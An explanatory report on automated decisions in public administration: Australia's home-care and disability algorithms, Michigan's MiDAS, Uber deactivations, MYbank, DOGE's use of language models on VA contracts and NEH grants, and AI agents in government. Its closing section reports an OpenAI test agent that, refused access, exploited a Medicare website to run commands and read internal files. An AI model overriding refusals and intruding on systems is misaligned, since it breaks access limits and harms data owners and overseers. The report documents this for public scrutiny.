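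Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that about 86% of the systems were for government employees rather than the public. How employees use the results of those systems matters to applicants, but the register rarely explains this or describes the employees' training. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. Its entry gives almost no information about how officers check a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether the flag is a suggestion or automatically triggers a search.

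Das and colleagues studied the register, not the departments themselves, so some departments may have careful review procedures that they haven't described there. Other systems are hard to find in the register. Chinook, which immigration officers use to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, doesn't appear by name. It may be listed under another name, but a student refused a permit would have no easy way to find it.

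## Examining systems whose results staff cannot change

A caseworker with many files to sign will rarely disagree with the software, but when she does, she can change the award. Some agencies and companies don't give their staff that power. They may want to save on wages, or to make sure that people who give the same answers get the same result whoever interviews them. Both aims are reasonable, but removing that power makes a bad rule more harmful, because nobody who meets the applicant can make an exception.

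### Eight levels of home care in Australia

Australia's Support at Home programme, which pays for older people's care in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that funding ranges from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and that being placed one level too low costs a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm decides how urgent the case is. Urgency matters because over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

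The interview covers physical health, memory and social circumstances, and the assessor can use up to 11 established clinical questionnaires. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the funding calculation in guidance and emails that it released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm works in three layers:

1. It classifies what the person can do without help.
2. It takes account of how well the person's existing support meets those needs.
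3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one case more complicated than another with similar abilities and support.

The legal rules set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, as the Allegheny child-welfare score does, but an official noted in October 2025 that the rules don't specify the equations. An applicant with a copy of the rules therefore couldn't have worked out her own level.

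Assessors can also type notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If Ruth Dale lived in Australia and the form had no question about nights, her assessor could note that she needed help then. The note might change the advice Ruth got on spending her money, but not the amount she received.

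The department says none of this is AI. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* quotes a department statement that it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct the assessments and had no plans to introduce it. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department describes the IAT as a rules-based classification algorithm rather than a machine-learning model. The national auditor, the ANAO, also calls it rules-based on its page for the *Aged Care Single Assessment System* audit.

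That description seems fair, except that people may not have chosen every number in the third layer, because regression weights normally come from past data. But the label makes little difference to an applicant if her assessor can't change the result.

### Removing the override

The department began developing the tool in 2020. It ran a small trial in 2022 with actors playing older people, then a national one from April 2023 that collected 22,002 assessments. Assessors could override the tool during the trials. Officials told the Senate that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove that power.

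The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the national trial's data for the department, mainly to judge whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised that such a system should run for a while without directly affecting anyone's funding. It did not check the modelling, and its remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

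Some of the data were also sparse. Assessors completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression for fewer than 3% of people, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for using them. They did few memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

The department cited these 22,000 assessments in answers it prepared for assessors who might ask how it knew the algorithm was right. The assessments are weak evidence that it was. The Hindustan Times article explains that experts estimated how much support people with particular answers would need, and that no public study has followed people to see whether the support they got was enough. The department also changed the algorithm later, using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials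 did not consult anyone on the final version.

Assessment organisations received the final instructions on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. The override button stayed on the screen because assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. But they were not to use it to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor use of the button and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers, though it promised to be supportive at first.

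The department's case for removing the override is that human discretion had produced unequal results. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the inquiry that assessors had approved 20–25% of people for the highest of the old programme's four levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds. Money can go unspent because there aren't enough carers, and some places may have had frailer applicants, but such a wide gap in approval rates probably reflects differences between assessors. Still, requiring written reasons for each override and looking for assessors who used it unusually often would have reduced the inconsistency without forcing staff to accept results they thought were wrong.

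### What the delegate decides

Before a result takes effect, it goes to an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists funding classifications for ongoing home support among its automated decisions. But Julia Atkinson, another official, told the inquiry that the delegate does make a decision, which is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

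Checking the answers is useful because an algorithm can't correct a wrong entry. But the delegate checks only the facts that go into the decision. If those are right, the delegate has to approve the resulting level, even if it seems far too low.

The department relies on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level and, in the department's view, allows no other result. Senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected that the section doesn't mention overrides. In his *Senate Speech* (2026), he said nobody had told the committee that guidelines would forbid them. Both may be right about the text, because a rule that completely fixes the level would rule out any other level without mentioning overrides. That would also explain how a committee could read the rule without noticing that it took away assessors' discretion.

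### Signs of error

Applicants have 28 days to ask the department to review a decision. By the time Pugh gave evidence, the department had received about 800 requests to review assessment organisations' decisions. It had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%). Requests had reached 989 by mid-June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 130.

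The 13% is not an error rate, because most requests were still undecided and people who ask for a review differ from those who don't. Reviewers also seem to have been bound by the same rules as the delegates. If so, a reviewer who found that every answer was correct had to confirm the level, even if the formula had set it too low. Some of the 157 decisions the department left unchanged may therefore be correct applications of a bad formula.

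The government has cited the low share of applicants who seek a review as evidence that the tool works. Critics reply that older people and their families find the process unfamiliar and difficult. Applicants who don't know how their answers produced the result also have little basis for challenging it, so the number of requests can't settle whether the tool works.

Other evidence suggests real problems but doesn't show how common they are. Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite serious needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home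 Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists the IAT, co-payments and price rises among the features that it says too often speed up people's decline and send them into hospital or residential care. It blames these features together, so the algorithm's share of the harm is unclear.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which were to explain automated decisions and publish their rules, and to have a body to audit them. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether outside experts could use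 it to reproduce people's results.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that many outcomes were inappropriate. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or estimate how many were wrong. His view deserves some weight because he had read the complaints, but complaints can't show how the algorithm performs for people who never complained.

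### Editing the answers instead

The government made its first exception on 4 June 2026, with a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Until 29 June, a finished assessment was locked even if someone noticed a mistake. From that date, the government let a delegate return it to the assessor, who could correct the answers and run the algorithm again. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the delegate would see both the old result and the new one.

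This helps when an assessor has ticked the wrong box, but not when the answers are right and the formula gives too little, the problem that critics such as Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent opponent of the tool, most want fixed. It may also tempt staff to change true answers to get the level they think is right, much as some Polish job counsellors reportedly steered their interviews. The department's data would then show people as frailer than they were, and anyone checking the algorithm against those data would overestimate its accuracy.

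A bill to restore the override passed the Senate on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). It would let qualified assessors change a result, require notices to explain how the tool and the assessor's judgement contributed to it, and allow a reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought their result was wrong. Aged Care Insite describes an override for cases where the tool has underestimated someone's needs. If assessors could only raise results, as Spanish police officers could only raise VioGén's risk levels, the override would protect applicants but would not correct awards that were too generous.

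The governing Labor party opposed the bill. Egan, in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026), reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised the government's own form of oversight instead. In October the government announced a review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The Ombudsman had recommended that delegates be able to replace any result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests, but the department only noted the recommendation. A year after the launch, assessors still had no general power to override the tool, and in late November a Senate committee also called for a change in the law.

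### Computed budgets for disabled people

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. Until now, staff have built each person's budget from individual supports. Changes to the law in October 2024 allowed a different method, which the agency that runs the scheme, the NDIA, describes in *a new way of planning*. A trained assessor talks to the participant about daily life, using a questionnaire about personal circumstances and questions based on I-CAN v6, an established assessment tool. The assessor's report then goes into a calculation, and the law requires the agency to set the budget by a method set out in the rules.

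The agency promises that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" will always approve the plans. But staff can be given the power to approve a result without the power to change it, as Australia's home-care delegates are. If the method turns each report into a single figure, the person approving the plan can send back a faulty report but can't lawfully choose a better budget. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that staff had been told in an internal briefing that they would have no discretion to amend the computed plans.

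Participants will be able to ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can normally replace an agency's decision with its own. According to the Guardian's report, the tribunal would no longer be able to alter a computed plan or restore funding and could only send the person for another assessment. A new assessment would help someone whose assessor had misunderstood her, but if the first assessment was accurate, another accurate one would go through the same method and probably produce the same budget.

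A 2026 bill went further and proposed a power to automate evaluative decisions, which require a judgement about the person. Deciding whether a disability is likely to be permanent, for example, means weighing medical evidence, whereas checking whether an applicant is under 65 needs only a date of birth. German law generally does not allow software to make evaluative decisions.

The bill has become law, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. Minister Butler's *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* lists safeguards for participants who need continuous 24-hour care among the bill's provisions. These may protect the people with the most to lose from a low budget, but they don't help anyone else whose circumstances the method doesn't account for.

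Computed budgets come into use gradually after the law passes. The agency aimed to move its first participants to the new planning from mid-2026 and said many others would see no change for some time. Until enough people have computed budgets, nobody can measure how often the method gets them wrong. The agency's consultation involved over 100 events and 7,000 people, and was wider than the health department's consultation on the final home-care algorithm. Consultation can reveal a missing question, but to find out whether the budgets are adequate, the agency would have to compare them with what participants turn out to need.

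### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that also decided whether claimants had lied. It compared what they had reported with wage records from their employers, and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, an error much like Robodebt's.

When the figures didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had deliberately given false information. She had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant didn't reply, the software could treat the mismatch as fraud and issue the finding without staff looking at it.

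Mistakes and lies can produce the same mismatch, but Michigan law treated them very differently. Someone who had received US$3,000 too much by mistake might have to repay it. If she had committed fraud, the agency could add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of US$15,000 before interest. It could also take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after lawyers, claimants and the state's auditors pointed out problems. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that about 93% were wrong. It also reviewed roughly 31,000 findings in which staff were involved and concluded that about 44% were wrong.

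The 93% is the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, not the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong. Some of the people affected may still have owed money because of an honest overpayment. The lower error rate of 44% when staff were involved suggests that they caught some mistakes, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, so giving staff some part in the process was nowhere near enough.

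In 2017 Michigan settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to finish reviewing the cases and repay people it had wrongly charged. Claimants also sued for the harm the accusations had caused, such as bankruptcies. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay US$20 million. Michigan law now requires an employee to examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion, not just sign off, before the agency finds that someone lied on purpose.

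### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber's software decides which drivers can work. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million for automating some of those decisions in Europe between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

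The software used trip records and customers' ratings. It suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. It also deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber chose these reasons and set the rules. Customers supplied the ratings, but didn't necessarily know that a low one could help end a driver's job.

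The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in temporarily suspending drivers for suspected fraud, or in temporarily or permanently deactivating them for low ratings. Blocked drivers can't earn money through the app, so these decisions affected them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

Uber rejects part of this account and plans to appeal. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's statement that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

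The 126 drivers are a small part of the case, because the figure covers one year and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Even a short suspension can cost a driver the week's rent. The count is still relevant to whether the penalty, which the authority based on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, fits the harm.

The dispute over permanent deactivations is about facts, and Uber should have logs showing whether an employee opened each file before the account closed. An earlier case gives some reason for caution about Uber's claims of human review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement in dismissing several drivers for suspected fraud was much more than symbolic. That case concerned different drivers and mostly a different reason for dismissal, so it doesn't settle who is right about low ratings.

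To expose the errors, drivers had to request their data, find out how the decisions worked and persuade regulators in two countries to act. Six years passed between the complaint and the fine. The fine goes to the state, so it doesn't replace anyone's lost earnings. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

### Loans in three minutes

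Automation can also make help available where an employee would cost too much. MYbank, a Chinese online bank that the financial technology company Ant helped found in 2015, lends mainly to very small businesses. It advertises a "3-1-0" service, meaning three minutes to apply, one second to approve and no human involvement. If a loan officer reviewed a small shopkeeper's application, the officer's time could easily cost more than the loan would earn in interest.

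MYbank's models use records the shopkeeper has already created, such as sales on Alibaba's shopping sites and payments through Alipay, Ant's payment app. The models estimate the risk of lending to her and help set the loan amount and interest rate. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that the bank used more than 3,000 variables and that its default rate was about 1%. By the end of 2023, loans in serious arrears made up about 2.3% of its lending.

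These figures are low for small loans without collateral, which suggests that the models can identify many people who will repay. But they cover only the people MYbank accepted, so they don't measure how many of the shopkeepers it refused would also have repaid. Fast growth can also make a bank's lending look better than it is, because new loans have had little time to go bad. If a bank has 2 million yuan of bad loans out of 100 million, lending another 100 million cuts the rate from 2% to 1% without improving any of the old loans.

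Hau and colleagues, in *Fintech Credit and Entrepreneurial Growth* (2024), measured how access to automated credit affected sellers on Alibaba's platform by comparing those just above and just below a credit-score cut-off. Sellers with access to credit increased their sales faster and got better customer ratings. Since sellers so close to the cut-off should be much alike, this is fairly good evidence that credit helped them. It is weaker evidence of how credit affects sellers far from the cut-off, or of whether the cut-off was in the right place.

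People set the credit policy that determines the cut-off. Suppose a loan of 10,000 yuan earns the bank 300 yuan if the borrower repays and loses it 6,000 if she doesn't. Lending pays, on average, when the chance of default is below

300/(300 + 6,000) ≈ 4.8%.

If the government then presses banks to charge small businesses less, and the gain falls to 200 yuan, the limit drops to about 3.2%. A shopkeeper with a 4% risk would lose her loan. Managers could keep lending to her by accepting lower profits, which would also be a policy choice.

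The bank doesn't need staff to approve ordinary applicants, but they can intervene in some cases. Rules that China's banking regulator issued in July 2020 require banks that lend online to supplement automatic approval with a manual check and to specify what triggers it. A refused shopkeeper can't count on triggering the check, but she may be able to borrow from another lender. By contrast, an Australian turned down for Support at Home can't avoid the algorithm by applying to the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, because the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses the same algorithm to classify people for both.

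### Whether any of these systems chose its own aim

None of the five cases shows aim-level autonomy. People decided to ration home care by need, set disability budgets by formula, pursue unemployment fraud, remove drivers with low ratings and lend to small businesses at a profit, and people chose or approved the rules. Fitting procedures probably supplied some of the numbers, as in MYbank's models and the third layer of the Australian home-care algorithm, but nothing suggests that any system adopted a new goal or changed its own policy.

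Four of the systems had case-level autonomy over at least some decisions, and the disability scheme could have it once computed budgets are in use. Where staff lost the power to change results, their discretion passed mostly to the people who wrote the rules, such as ministers and managers, rather than to the software.

| Step | Home care (IAT) | Disability budgets, as planned | MiDAS | Uber, as the regulator found | MYbank |
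|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Government | Parliament and government | State government | Company | Bank's owners and managers, under government pressure |
| Choose the data | Government sets the questions; assessors record the answers | Government sets the questions; assessors write the report | Agency and its contractors | Company | Bank's staff |
| Infer something | Software | Assessor, then the method in the rules | Software | Software | Software |
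| Set the rule or threshold | Government, probably with some fitted weights | Government | Agency and its contractors | Company | Managers, using fitted models |
| Decide the case | Software; a delegate checks the answers | The method computes the budget; staff approve it | Software, in the fully automated cases | Software; Uber denies this for permanent deactivations | Software |
| Carry it out | Staff and software | Agency | Software sends the finding; the agency collects the money | Software blocks the account | Software pays out the loan |
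| Review it | Staff, who seem able to correct answers but not the formula's result | Staff and a tribunal, which reportedly can only order a new assessment | Staff and judges, if the claimant appealed | Staff, according to Uber | Staff, if something triggers a manual check |

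## Giving language-model agents authority over public money and records

The Australian home-care tool, MiDAS and MYbank's models all used rules that people had set before anyone applied. An agency that uses a language model can skip much of that work by writing an instruction in ordinary English, which the model interprets as each case arrives.

### From an instruction to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to an ordinary program that can run searches, send messages or make payments. The program gives the model instructions, a list of tools and the details of a case. The model responds with a request, such as a search of the hospital's files for Ruth Dale. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to choose its next request. This continues until the model reports that it has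 finished or the program reaches a limit.

The model has no information about Ruth beyond that text. If a search returns only the first page of a long file, the model works from that page alone. Refusals also arrive as text. When the hospital's computer denies the agent access to a record, the model has to pick a next step, which could be to stop, to refer the question to an official or to look for another way to open the record.

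The program that runs the model matters as much as the model. Suppose the county tells its agent never to pay a care agency without approval. If that rule exists only in the instructions, the model will probably follow it, but nothing blocks the payment when it doesn't. If the program holds every payment until an official approves it, the model can't pay anyone without approval, however it interprets its instructions.

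If the county tells its agent to "give extra hours to people who urgently need them", the model has to define "urgently", just as it would have to define "fairly" if told to clear a backlog fairly. It may also define the word differently from one case to the next. It might treat Ruth's high chance of a hospital stay as urgent, then judge the next applicant by whether anyone is home at night. Code with a fixed threshold applies the same definition to everyone, whether or not that definition is right.

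### Contracts marked "munchable"

The US government used language models this way in 2025, though the system was simpler than an agent. A program gave the model one record at a time, and the model labelled it without using tools. That February, President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House unit for cutting spending.

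At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, DOGE assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, to help find contracts to cancel. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of a tool for this the next day. It used older OpenAI models to decide which contracts were "munchable", his word for ones the VA could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts it had flagged.

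The tool went through each contract twice, first to extract details such as its value and then to label it. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica found that the instructions told the model to spare direct patient care and flag work that VA staff could do themselves, without explaining what a hospital needs to run. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the opening lines, which protected healthcare computing "directly supporting patient care". The model still flagged internet connections for VA offices because it judged them to be several layers removed from patients. That reading of "directly" is defensible, but cancelling the connections would leave the offices without internet access.

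In a third of cases, one of the model's stated reasons was that VA staff could do the work. Lavingia acknowledged to ProPublica that the VA couldn't hire people to do it because of a government hiring freeze. For one contract, the model found none of the details it was searching for, but still classified the work as administrative and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. Robodebt had similarly treated missing payslips as a reason to decide against the person.

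The model's output also listed about 1,100 contracts at US$34 million each, when some were worth as little as US$35,000. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such figures. But ProPublica noticed that whenever the instructions were revised to fix earlier mistakes, it was because the model had flagged too few contracts. Revising only in that direction has the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a contract, even if no one explicitly sets a new threshold.

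Lavingia said that no one should follow his code blindly and that people reviewed every contract before the VA cancelled it. The VA also described several rounds of review by its own experts. It is reasonable to use software to choose which of around 76,000 contracts to read first, and staff could read 2,000 flagged contracts for half an hour each in 1,000 hours. It's unclear whether they did. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had a few hours to defend a contract in no more than 255 characters.

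ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled VA contracts that the tool had flagged, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and might have cancelled some of those two dozen without the tool. Outsiders cannot work out how often staff overrode the tool, because the list of cancellations the VA gave Congress was "riddled with errors", according to two senators whose complaint ProPublica reported.

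### A question about DEI

More is known about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), because scholars and writers sued and a court made the government hand over its files. The NEH gives grants for research, books and archives. Outside experts normally review each application, then staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chairperson decides. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over US$100 million, within a few days.

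McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how this happened. NEH staff had first rated each grant by how much it involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or other subjects named in Trump's orders. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees who had never administered a grant, then took over. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. In the prompt, which Fortune (2026) quotes from the plaintiffs' exhibit, Fox also told ChatGPT not to use phrases such as "this initiative".

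That question worked as a rule for allocating money, but Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as possible, so a grant could fail because of one word in its description. ChatGPT never received the applications, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read them.

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
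| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced local officials; the reply ended with "#DEI" |
| Digitising old medical books with paper flaps | It would fill a gap in digitisation and so promote "inclusivity" |
| Digitising Black newspapers from mid-century California | It would share "underrepresented voices" |

The third answer is at least a fair reply to the question. But the law governing the NEH directs it to support work on minority cultures, so even a correct "yes" was a poor reason to cancel a grant. The first answer doesn't connect the grant to DEI.

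Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, who didn't know that a chatbot had written the explanations. McDonald asked DOGE to continue any project whose explanation showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. McDonald had objected and been overruled, so the problem wasn't that a busy official signed whatever the computer suggested.

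The model's own influence is harder to judge. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden. A "no" from ChatGPT didn't save a grant, since the court certified a separate group of claimants whose grants DOGE had cancelled without marking them as DEI. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". For many of these grants, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a decision people had more or less made already.

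### What the court decided

McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful because they discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The judge also found that DOGE had no legal power to choose which grants to end, because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chairperson and the president's orders had made DOGE an adviser.

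The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". SDNY Blog quotes her reasoning that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. She ordered the government to withdraw the grant cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

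The grant cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had classified every grant perfectly, because DOGE lacked the power to act on the answers and because cancelling grants for their viewpoint is unconstitutional.

### Asking the same question in different words

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave Fox reasons to cancel because his repeated questions implied that he wanted them. That is plausible but untested. Fox could have tested it in an afternoon by rewording the question for the same descriptions, for example by asking whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI, and counting how many answers changed.

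Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran a similar test on moral choices in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave several models dilemmas and reversed the wording of the question, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording, and so gave opposite advice on the same facts. People didn't show this pattern. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows why an agency needs to check the wording of its own prompt. This tendency can also change with the task, since ChatGPT often answered "yes" to Fox.

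Fox's spreadsheet contained about 1,160 descriptions. If rewording the question changed 5% of the answers, about 58 grants would depend on his wording. An agency could put each case to the model in several wordings and send any case with mixed answers to an official. This would catch answers that change with the wording, but not wrong answers that stay the same.

### Albania's AI minister

In the US cases, people used a model to help them cut spending, whereas Albania announced that it would put software in charge. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an animated woman in traditional dress, as a member of his cabinet. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would judge every bid for a public contract independently. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports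 that Rama promised it would be immune to bribes and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

A company can't bribe software, but it could bribe the people who write the tender's requirements, enter the bids or maintain the system. If only one firm could meet the specification, that firm would win even if Diella scored every bid perfectly.

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people get documents. Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders* reports that Rama planned to move tender decisions from ministries to Diella step by step. Diella's legal position was vague from the start. Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* reports that the president gave Rama responsibility for Diella's creation and functioning, but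 avoided calling it a ministerial post when journalists asked.

There is no good public evidence that Diella has since decided a tender. In May 2026, *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) still described its procurement role as one the prime minister had said it would take on. The Albanian Government has described a different reform, which moved purchasing from ministries and main agencies to a Central Purchasing Operator. The government says many past failings came from a lack of expertise rather than corruption, and it wants the new body to become a centre of procurement expertise, which suggests a plan for better-trained officials.

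Diella's visible activity has consisted of appearances. It addressed parliament from a large screen, and DW notes that people may write its scripts. The actor whose face it uses has sued over her image. Albania also plans 83 assistants, one for each of the ruling party's members of parliament, and expects them to be working by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault lists tasks such as transcribing sessions, briefing members on what they missed and suggesting replies in debates, none of which gives the software authority over a contract.

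### The Emirates' two-year plan

The United Arab Emirates has a much larger programme. On 23 April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, as The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reports. The plan also covers half of government "sectors" and "operations". Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

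Reports differ on how much the agents will do alone. News On AIR (2026) describes decisions with "minimal human intervention", while Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* describes systems that carry out decisions and introduce improvements without any. The difference is large. An agent that renews a trade licence when the papers are in order has case-level autonomy. If it also changed which papers a business must provide, because that seemed like an improvement, it would have some aim-level autonomy.

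In May the UAE cabinet approved a list of federal services for the first phase, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to the Dubai Media Office. Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that officials were still building the technology and data infrastructure in August. The UAE has set a deadline, but there is little evidence yet on how its agents make decisions.

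The target could be easy to meet, depending on what counts as converting a service. A ministry might count a service when an agent checks the forms and an official still decides, or only when the agent does everything. News On AIR reports that the government will assess its agencies on how quickly they adopt AI. This gives agencies a reason to automate simple renewals first, which is sensible, but also to move on to harder decisions before they have measured the errors.

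### How often agents act without approval

Data on agents in use come mostly from the companies that sell them, and mostly concern programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which is reasonable for code that a programmer can test and undo.

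Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or 8,000 in every million, looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these judgements from limited context, and "involved in some way" is a much weaker standard than meaningful human involvement. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, so the Emirates can't use these figures to estimate how often an official would check an agent that awards licences. Anthropic's findings do suggest that people approve fewer individual steps as they get used to an agent, and a benefits office should expect the same of its staff.

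### The Medicare portal

An agent can also reach government records that nobody meant it to see. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending as part of a test. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on government documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a weakness in the Medicare site that let it run commands on the server without a password.

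The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Albanese's complaint that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The site returned its refusals as text, and the model then generated requests that tried another route to the figures.

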